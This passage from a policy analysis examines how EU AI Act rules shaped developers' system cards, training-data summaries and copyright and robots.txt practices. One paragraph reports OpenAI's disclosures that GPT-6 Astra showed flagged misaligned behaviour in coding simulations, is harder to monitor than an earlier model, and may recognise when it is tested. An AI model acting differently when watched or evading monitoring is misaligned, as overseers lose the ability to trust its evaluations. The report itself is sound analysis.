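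The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic, the team gathered the information with an AI agent's help. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A high score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into the exercise.

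| Company | Score out of 100 | Position on the Code when scored |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Signed |
| Writer | 72 | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Not signed |
| Anthropic | 46 | Signed |
| Google | 41 | Signed |
| Amazon | 39 | Signed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Signed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not signed |
| Meta | 31 | Not signed |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not signed |
| Mistral | 18 | Signed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Not signed |
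| xAI | 14 | Signed the safety chapter only |

Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but a large part of the fall could come from changes to the test. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several criteria stricter. Of the 100 items, 55 were completely new and only nine were unchanged. Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

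Signatories scored 45 on average, 11 points more than the other companies. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points. The medians are nine points apart, at 40 and 31, but with only 13 companies, neither comparison is strong evidence.

The Code almost certainly didn't cause the difference. The companies chose their models in May 2025, and the Commission published the Code in July, when scoring had already begun. Wan and colleagues conclude that the Code had not influenced the transparency they measured. Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write the Code, so he had little reason to play down its effect. More open companies may have been more willing to sign it.

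The index is more useful as a baseline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between developers mainly to how much each company values transparency, not to industry-wide pressures. If EU rules become such a pressure, low scorers should disclose more in later editions, especially about training data, which the Act requires developers to summarise publicly.

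### System cards before and after August 2025

The index provides a baseline for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from just before the duties began. It counts anything a company has made public, including in its submission to the researchers, so the system cards may have contained less than the table shows.

| Public information | OpenAI's o3 | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Google's Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
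| Results of risk tests at release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names of outside parties hired to test for risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against theft of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | No | No | No |
| Energy used in training | No | No | No |

"No" here means the company did not meet the index's standard. Google may have published some risk information that was too late or too vague to count.

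OpenAI's later cards vary in scope. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December for GPT-5.2, describes the safeguards as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards and refers readers back to them. This is reasonable for a developer that releases models every few months, but the practice also makes a card's length a poor measure of transparency, because a short card may rely on details published in earlier ones.

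The 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers the model's unwanted behaviour in more depth than OpenAI's earlier cards did, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also discloses in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the evaluations can show.

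These findings bear on loss of control, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, so EU rules might encourage this sort of detail. But OpenAI also had reasons of its own. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI wrote before the release, discusses an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and describes the stronger safeguards OpenAI had added since. OpenAI also promised to publish the system card at launch, though the index had already credited it with publishing risk results on time for o3.

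Anthropic's practice also seems largely unchanged in the areas where it was already strong. In July 2026, Anthropic said it published a system card or an addendum with each new model family, covering capabilities, limitations, safety tests, red-teaming and some information on training. It named the UK's and the US government's AI testing institutes and METR among its outside evaluators. The page describing the cards doesn't mention compute or energy, and it links the cards to voluntary commitments, such as those made at the Seoul summit, rather than to EU law. But the page is about voluntary commitments, so its omission of the AI Act is weak evidence of the company's motives.

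Google had the most room to improve. Its cards for later models would be a real change from Gemini 2.5 if they named outside evaluators and gave risk results at release, but the 2025 index is too early to measure this. Wan and colleagues see the Code's influence in the content of one Google document, the September 2025 safety framework, which added harmful manipulation as a risk category, though the new category doesn't guarantee that each model's card will include test results.

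The evidence that EU rules changed system cards is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they changed safety frameworks. Several frameworks began to cover manipulation after the Code made this compulsory. The best-documented change in the cards is OpenAI's fuller reporting on misaligned behaviour, which has plausible causes other than the Code.

### Reports that don't wait for a launch

A system card describes a model at release, but risks can change later. Users may find new ways around the safeguards, or the developer may connect the model to more powerful tools. Developers also use some models internally before releasing them. The Code deals with part of this problem by having developers send the AI Office updates to the Model Report.

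Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and also sends them to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect directors. While a system card mainly covers one model or family, a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains whether the company should continue developing and deploying them. It describes how a model could cause harm and which safeguards are in use.

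A Risk Report therefore resembles a public version of the argument in a Model Report to the AI Office. The intervals between reports are similar too, so it would make sense for Anthropic to use the same analysis for both. But the Risk Reports are voluntary, so they are better evidence that a company can go beyond the Code than that the Code changed what the company publishes.

OpenAI has also committed to reviewing its reports between launches, but its framework does not promise a public report at fixed intervals. Its six-monthly check may lead to a revised Model Report that only the AI Office sees, or to a decision that no revision is needed. Someone comparing the two companies' websites could easily conclude that only Anthropic reassesses its models regularly.

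### Why public documents understate compliance in Europe

Suppose a developer signs the Code, shortens its system cards from 100 pages to 80, and starts sending the AI Office a 150-page Model Report for each model. Anyone comparing the cards would conclude that the developer had become less open, but the AI Office would know far more than before. The developer might also have run new tests to write the report. If those tests led it to retrain the model, customers in Tokyo would benefit from the change but wouldn't know the reason for it.

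Developers have a reason to move information from public documents to confidential filings. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's risks could expose the company to lawsuits from people the model harms. Confidential filings carry less of that danger, and they don't give competitors technical details. But writing two versions costs money, and a company that has already prepared a careful report for the AI Office can publish parts of it at little extra cost. The Code permits either approach.

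An unchanged system card is therefore weak evidence that the practice came before the Code. A longer card doesn't prove EU influence either, because a more capable model usually needs more tests, whatever the law requires.

Outside evaluators could provide some independent evidence, since the Code lets them keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office could also publish totals, such as how many Model Reports included outside testing or led to new safeguards, without revealing what any company wrote. Partnership on AI has asked that later versions of the Code specify more clearly what developers should make public and when. The rules for the training-data summary already specify this, so the summary is a better test of whether EU law changes what people outside Europe can read.

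## Public summaries of training data

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, including providers of open-weight models and companies that refused to sign the Code. For seven months after the requirement took effect in August 2025, researchers could not find a summary from any leading developer. By the time enforcement began on 2 August 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all published some. The summaries follow an EU template, and people outside Europe can read them, which makes them the clearest public change the AI Act has caused. But the large developers left out much of the information the template specifies, most notably the list of websites they copied from.

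### What developers have to publish and what they can keep secret

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries began. According to the notice, a summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to the final fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

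In the first of the template's three sections, the developer identifies itself and the model, gives the date the model reached the EU market, and ticks a size range for each kind of data. The ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all ticked the highest range, so this answer doesn't distinguish their models.

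The second section, on sources, is the longest. The amount of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the developer has to publish | What it can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its kind | The names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of data | The partners and the works |
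| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description | The names of the rest |
| Websites it crawled | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| Its own users' data | Whether it used chats or data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
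| Text or images made by AI | The names of models on the market that produced them, and some information about other models | How much it used |

Small companies can list fewer domains. In the third section, the developer describes how it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal material.

A novelist can learn from a summary, at most, that a developer crawled a website that hosts her book, but not whether it trained on the book. If the site isn't among the top 10%, the Commission recommends but doesn't require that the developer answer her questions about it. Developers also don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources, information that may be commercially valuable.

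Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the template, wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for settling for broad ranges. Open Future also doubts that full summaries would give away trade secrets. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that the leading developers all pre-train on much the same public web, so their lists of top domains would look nearly identical. If that's right, publishing the lists would tell competitors little, though it could still help rightsholders who want to sue a developer.

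### From five summaries to eighty

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, made the first systematic search for these summaries. They looked through model repositories, developers' legal pages and technical reports, starting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They found no summaries from any of the six. As of 12 January 2026, they had five documents to assess. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, an image-generation company. The fifth was a file Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. It resembled the template, but Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

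The researchers scored each document on 242 narrow questions, such as whether the provider had given its name. Each answer earned zero, half a point or a full point, and important questions counted for more. The transparency grade covered clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness grade depended on how easily people could find and understand the information. The Swiss summary for the Apertus family of models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. The company answered a question about the data it had used by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

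A low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that volunteered more. Also, one researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so no summary had two independent scores to compare.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit did this work, has continued the search. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, it had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one.

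Those figures come from searches and don't cover every model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, is on neither list. Of the 16 summaries awaiting grades, 12 are for Microsoft models, including Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, which don't need summaries until August 2027. The list of missing summaries may also be too long, because one document can cover several models. For example, the tracker lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as lacking a summary, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and names Flash-Lite as part of it. Dividing the total of 80 by 126 therefore doesn't give a compliance rate.

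### The rush before enforcement

In December 2025, Open Future found only brief descriptions of training data in the documentation for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models. OpenAI gave a single sentence, listing its sources as the public internet, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). The leading developers had still published no summaries on 4 March, when Blankvoort and colleagues suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

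The summaries were then published close together. The table compares the date each model became available with the date on its summary. Most dates come from the developers' documents, but those for two models come from the AI Accountability Lab's evaluations of *Gemma 4* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026).

| Model | Available from | Date on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2 July 2026 |
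| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Google's Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Meta's Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |

All eight dates fall in July 2026, the last month before the AI Office could impose fines. But in its notice, the Commission tells developers to publish a summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. By that standard, Google was more than seven months late with Gemini 3 Pro, and only the summaries for Muse Image and Claude Opus 5 were clearly on time.

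These are the dates of the latest updates, so some first versions came earlier. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked version 1, but that label isn't reliable evidence of a first publication. OpenAI put the same label on its GPT-5.5 summary of 29 July, although AI Accountability Lab had already graded one dated 26 June (*GPT-5.5*, 2026). Meta's Muse Spark document is a second version, and the lab could not find the first. Still, the large developers appear to have started publishing between March and July 2026, after the duty began but before anyone could enforce it.

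Approaching fines are the most likely reason so many companies finished their summaries in the same month. Developers also needed time to trace data they had collected over many years, which is harder for OpenAI than for a small project that trains on a few public datasets, but that doesn't explain the shared timing. The timing fits Bradford's argument that foreign companies respond to EU rules when regulators can punish them.

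Signing the Code made no visible difference to whether or when developers published summaries. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark says that Meta is not a signatory, yet Meta published at about the same time as Google and OpenAI. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image was ready a day before the model launched. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, has also published summaries for its Grok models.

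Developers differ in how they have treated their older models. OpenAI and Google later wrote summaries for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The lab has found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models, but none for six earlier ones. Those six include Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released three days after the duty began, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anthropic released both after 2 August 2025, so the grace period until August 2027 does not cover them. The lab also found no summaries for OpenAI's video model Sora 2, its open-weight GPT-OSS, or 14 Google models.

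IBM's case is more surprising because it came first in the 2025 transparency index and signed the Code. The tracker has no summaries from IBM and lists four of its Granite models as lacking one. IBM may have published the same information elsewhere, or the lab may have missed the documents. If the tracker is right, a company can be unusually open about its models without producing the document that EU law requires.

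### How the grades differ

The tracker's best grades go mainly to small developers of open models. The table gives examples, with percentages from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ (97%) | A+ (97%) |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A (90%) | A+ (97%) |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ (81%) | B+ (85%) |
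| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ (71%) | C+ (62%) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ (66%) | D+ (47%) |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ (60%) | C (53%) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C (57%) | D+ (48%) |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C (57%) | C (51%) |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C (54%) | C (58%) |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C (53%) | D+ (48%) |

All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Seven of Anthropic's eight got a C for transparency, and the other got a C+. The main Chinese developers in the tracker received similar or slightly lower grades.

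Small developers also have less to disclose. Of the ten summaries that received at least a B+ on both counts, eight have no usefulness score for crawled data and none has one for user data, because those questions did not apply. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. The gap between its summary and Google's therefore partly reflects how much simpler its data is. The gap is still hard to excuse where both kinds of developer had to answer the same question. On public datasets, Apertus scored 100% for transparency and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6%, because Google described the sectors its datasets came from without naming any dataset.

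### What the large developers left out

Rightsholders would probably learn most from the list of crawled domains. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The four largest American developers each avoided the question in a different way:

- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services.
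- Google wrote that its most relevant domains were public websites in education, government, law and research.
- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists kinds of site too, and adds that the data includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net".
- Meta referred readers to a page about its web crawlers.

The template asks for domain names such as "example.com" and suggests a downloadable file, so developers can't plausibly have misunderstood it. Leaving out the names is stronger evidence of incomplete compliance than a C grade is, because checking whether they are listed doesn't require anyone to judge quality.

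Other answers are vague or odd. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which versions they used, so nobody can check which pages those versions contained. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI added a box marked "Other" and ticked that instead of "Yes" or "No". It also answered that it had not trained GPT-5.5 on users' interactions with the model, then wrote that it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI may have meant that nobody could have used GPT-5.5 before it existed, but a ChatGPT user could easily take the first answer to mean that their chats were not used for training. Meta gave the amount of audio in tokens, although the template asks for hours.

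The summaries contain some new information. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic had already named its main sources: the public web, private data from third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data generated inside the company. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a size range, the period over which it had crawled the web, and that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts". It also disclosed that it may use data from employees' work with unreleased models. OpenAI named GPT-5.4 as one of the models that generated training data for GPT-5.5.

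None of this shows that a developer changed its training data. A company could complete the whole template truthfully without removing any web pages. Publishing the list of domains might pressure it to remove some, because the list would expose it to complaints and lawsuits, but the large developers have so far withheld theirs. The AI Office is investigating the summaries, according to the lab, and may get fuller ones.

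### Public everywhere but hard to find

The summaries are written for Europe. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each name an Irish subsidiary as the provider and give the date the model reached the EU market. But the data described in the summaries also shaped the models people use in Brazil or Japan, and readers there can consult the same documents. By contrast, OpenAI gives EU customers a special form to request its technical documentation.

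Finding a summary is harder. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, not from its model documentation. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), Google, Anthropic and Mistral have dedicated pages, which the lab came across by accident, and Meta uses its transparency reports page. Someone outside the EU who has never heard of Article 53 would be unlikely to look in any of these places.

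Under the Commission's notice, developers should also publish the summary wherever they distribute the model. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative come close to this by putting theirs on the platform where anyone can download their models. If OpenAI and Google did the same, users worldwide would see the summaries without looking for an EU document. AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* proposes a central EU portal instead, which would help researchers everywhere, but people would still have to know it existed.

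### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, also requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, but it prescribes no template. The law covers generative AI systems and services offered to Californians, including free ones, if they were released or substantially modified on or after 1 January 2022. The EU duty has no such cut-off for older models.

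| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and the top crawled domains | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| Size | One of three ranges for each kind of data | The number of data points, which can be a general range |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent |
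| Personal data | Whether the developer used its users' data | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Dates | The latest date of collection, and the period of crawling | The period of collection, and when the developer first used the data |
| AI-generated data | Whether the developer used it, and which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |

The EU and California disclosures overlap enough that a developer could prepare most of both from the same records. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-5.5 would meet California's requirements on size, kinds of data and AI-generated data fairly well. But OpenAI doesn't state in it whether the training data includes copyrighted works or when it first used each dataset, both of which AB 2013 explicitly requires. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 has the same two gaps. Conversely, a developer could satisfy AB 2013 without naming its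 crawler, describing how it treats opt-outs or identifying the model that generated its synthetic data.

California's law can't explain why these companies published summaries on the EU template. Two months after it took effect, researchers still could not find such a summary from any leading developer, and the companies published theirs just before the EU's deadline. But people outside Europe would have received some of the same information without the EU rules, because California also required developers to disclose it. The EU rules mainly add detail on crawlers, opt-outs and AI-generated data, and they would add much more if developers published the list of domains.

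More detail would not necessarily make either law effective. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels on food and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A list of thousands of domains could help a publisher's lawyer find out whether a developer copied the publisher's site, but it would do little to help someone choose between two chatbots.

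## Copyright policies and web crawling outside Europe

The copyright duty in Article 53(1)(c) can require a developer to leave material out of its training data, which would affect customers everywhere if the developer trains only one model. Publishers can learn from a training-data summary that a developer crawled the web, but publishing the summary doesn't oblige the developer to exclude anything.

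Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns and similar information). Article 4(3) lets rightsholders opt out, which for online works they normally have to do in a machine-readable form. If they opt out, a developer needs permission to copy their works for training, unless it qualifies for a separate exception for scientific research.

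The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting opt-outs. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) notes that the Act leaves open whether the policy must ensure full compliance or only reasonable efforts. Lawyers disagree about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. If it doesn't, developers would generally need permission even from rightsholders who never opted out.

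### Recital 106 and models trained outside the EU

Each country's copyright law governs the copying that happens there. A developer that collects its data and trains its model in the United States could therefore argue that European opt-outs never applied to it.

EU lawmakers anticipated this argument in recital 106, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. It extends the copyright duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own.

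Quintais illustrates the dispute with an example from another legal scholar, Alexander Peukert. A company does all its copying and training in Japan, where the law on text and data mining differs from the EU's, and then offers the model in Europe. A European rightsholder who had opted out sues. Even if a European court accepted the case, it would apply Japanese law to the training, and the company would probably win.

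Supporters of recital 106 answer that it sets a condition for entering the European market. The company may train in Japan under Japanese law, but if it wants European customers, it must have respected European opt-outs, much as an imported toy must meet European safety rules wherever it was made. Critics reply that a recital can explain a duty but can't create one. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Japan. The law firm Bristows, in *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules*, also doubts that EU copyright law can reach that far. Quintais sides with the critics. Meta and Google funded the project for which he wrote his paper, although he states that he worked independently.

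The comparison with a toy is imperfect, because an unsafe toy is still unsafe when it reaches a European child, whereas a copy of a novel that a developer made in Japan and deleted after training never reaches Europe unless the model has memorised the text. But the critics' reading also has a problem. If training abroad were enough to avoid the duty, it would have little effect on most leading developers, since few of them are European.

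Some scholars suggest applying the duty whenever a developer copies from servers in the EU. That would be hard in practice because many websites store copies of their pages on servers around the world so that they load faster. A crawler might therefore fetch a Spanish newspaper's article from a server in Virginia.

Even if recital 106 binds developers, ignoring it would breach the AI Act, not copyright law. The Commission could fine the developer, but a rightsholder could only complain to the AI Office.

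### The Code's copyright commitments

Signatories can promise more than the law requires, so the Code could have avoided this dispute by including a commitment to honour opt-outs worldwide. According to Quintais, early drafts mentioned recital 106 or suggested such a commitment fairly clearly. The third draft left out the recital and toned down the suggestion, and he thought it unclear whether its measures still covered crawling outside the EU. The final copyright chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't mention the recital either. Its instruction to check national law before doing anything relevant to copyright "in the territory of the relevant Member State" favours a territorial reading. However, its commitments on crawling have no geographical limit and cover any crawler that a signatory uses, or has others use on its behalf, to collect training data.

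The last column of the table is a judgement about engineering and cost, and does not come from the Code.

| Commitment | What signatories promise | Could a developer do this only for Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful access (Measure 1.2) | Not to get round paywalls or other effective technical barriers | Not easily, if it trains one model on everything it collects |
| Piracy sites (Measure 1.2) | Not to crawl sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | Not easily, for the same reason |
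| Opt-outs (Measure 1.3) | To obey robots.txt and other established machine-readable signals | It could obey only European sites, but European works also appear on sites elsewhere |
| Infringing output (Measure 1.4) | To use safeguards against unlawful reproduction of training content, and to prohibit infringing uses | Yes, with a filter on the model's answers |
| Complaints (Measure 1.5) | To name a contact and deal with rightsholders' complaints | Yes |

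The commitment on piracy sites is the most distinctively European. If an Italian court found that a site had persistently pirated films, signatories would have to stop crawling it, and their new models everywhere would be trained without its content. That would be a clear case of spillover, but outsiders can't check whether this has happened because the large developers haven't published the domains they crawled.

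The drafters made it easier for developers to comply only in Europe with the rules on infringing output. In the third draft, they asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to limit how much a model memorises. Communia (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture and knowledge, reports that they reconsidered this because memorisation is a technical term without a legal definition. In the final version, they asked for safeguards against infringing output instead. A developer can reduce memorisation only by changing the model, which affects every customer, but it could switch on an output filter in Europe alone.

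Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes. They must also describe their whole copyright policy in a single document, but the Code only encourages them to publish a summary of it. Rightsholders can therefore learn more about how a developer's crawler behaves than about how the company handles books or datasets it obtained from others.

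### What a robots.txt file can express

A robots.txt file is a short text file that a site's owner places at a standard address on the site. Well-behaved crawlers read it before fetching anything else. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in OpenAI's training data could publish this:

```text
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data. The slash stands for every page on the site, and the asterisk covers all crawlers that the file doesn't name, including search engine crawlers.

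Robots.txt can't stop a crawler that ignores it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, points out that robots.txt dates from 1994 and can't verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. It also can't state a price or separate permission to train from permission to index a page or answer a user's question. The newspaper in the example can separate these permissions only because OpenAI gives its training crawler its own name. If a company used one crawler for both search and training, the newspaper would have to accept both or refuse both. The Code encourages signatories that run search engines to prevent an opt-out from harming a site's search listing, but doesn't require it.

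A robots.txt file also applies only to the website that hosts it. A photographer can block crawlers on her own site but not on other sites that have copied her pictures, even though her copyright covers those copies. Adding a file also doesn't remove copies that were collected earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both trained on the Common Crawl archive. The Code's commitment to obey robots.txt covers crawlers run by or for a signatory, but not archives that others have compiled independently, which the Code leaves to copyright law.

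Other signals can fill some of these gaps. Metadata inside an image file can carry an opt-out wherever the file goes. The internet company Cloudflare has devised an addition to robots.txt that lets site owners state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startups' websites. But the EU's intellectual property office found in 2025 that no single standard had emerged. Signatories to the Code commit to following such signals only if standards bodies have adopted them, or if rightsholders widely use them and the parties have broadly agreed on them. An author might also write "no AI training" in a site's terms and conditions. Quintais doubts that this counts as machine-readable, and courts in Germany and the Netherlands have considered the question.

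### What developers promise and what crawlers do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code's copyright chapter, so they have promised to obey robots.txt when they crawl for training data. Meta and xAI, which didn't sign that chapter, haven't made this promise under the Code.

Site owners can use the same controls wherever they are. Anthropic states in its *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, that it identifies its crawler openly and respects robots.txt, with no separate rule for European sites. A Canadian publisher can block OpenAI's GPTBot with the same two lines in robots.txt as a French publisher. Both can also use the name Google-Extended in that file to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models.

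Bradford's theory predicts this uniformity, but the controls are older than the AI Act's duties. By the end of 2023, a large share of the most-used news sites in ten countries were already blocking OpenAI's crawler, according to research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. Google-Extended was also in use before the Commission published the Code. The EU's 2019 copyright directive may have encouraged companies to offer these controls, but the Code can't have been the original cause. Anthropic connects its promise to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Trusted Tech Alliance, both voluntary.

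*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether crawlers do what their owners promise. The researchers put different robots.txt files on servers they controlled and recorded which bots obeyed them. One file set a slower crawl rate, while the strictest banned all fetching. Under the strictest file, a bot's score was the share of its visits that went to robots.txt itself. A fully obedient bot would score 1, while a bot that read the file 10 times and then fetched 30 forbidden pages would score 10 out of 40, or 0.25.

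Bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter. Crawlers for search-engine marketing complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual bots varied widely. AI assistants and search crawlers mostly fetch pages to answer questions, so their high compliance doesn't show that crawlers collecting training data comply as often. The study appeared before the Code, so it provides a baseline for measuring the Code's effect. Someone would have to repeat the test with the same bots to find out whether signatories' crawlers had improved more than those of Meta and xAI.

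*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites one study that found only moderate compliance with robots.txt among AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respect it. Part of the difference may come from spoofing, in which a scraper pretends to be a better-known company's crawler. If a scraper posed as GPTBot, for example, its violations would appear in a site's records as OpenAI's.

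Developers now lose more data by obeying robots.txt, because more sites use it to refuse AI crawlers. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text restricted from AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5% in several training datasets, and to more than a quarter on the most actively maintained sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites were far more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. A developer that respects every opt-out could therefore have worse news data unless it pays for licences. That gives developers a commercial reason to interpret the duty narrowly, for example by arguing that it depends on where they trained the model.

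### European courts on training and chatbot answers

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages the rights of composers and songwriters in Germany. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. It treated them as copies inside the models and held that the text-and-data-mining exception didn't cover them. The judgment was open to appeal and doesn't bind courts in other countries.

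If other courts accept this reasoning, it will matter less where a developer trains, because the copies enter Europe with the model. Filtering answers shown to Europeans might not be enough. The developer might have to license the songs or retrain the model without them, and customers elsewhere would probably get the retrained model too.

The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A court in Budapest referred the case in April 2025 and the EU court held a hearing in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The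 judges have yet to rule.

Szpunar recommends that the court decline to answer the questions on training. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasons that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training isn't an "online use" of the kind that press publishers' special right covers. He adds that, as a rule, the text-and-data-mining exception allows developers to train on protected works. If the judges agree with him about the exception, rightsholders who want to keep their works out of training will have to rely mainly on opting out. But if the judges decline to answer the questions on training, they will also leave open whether EU copyright law applies to training abroad.

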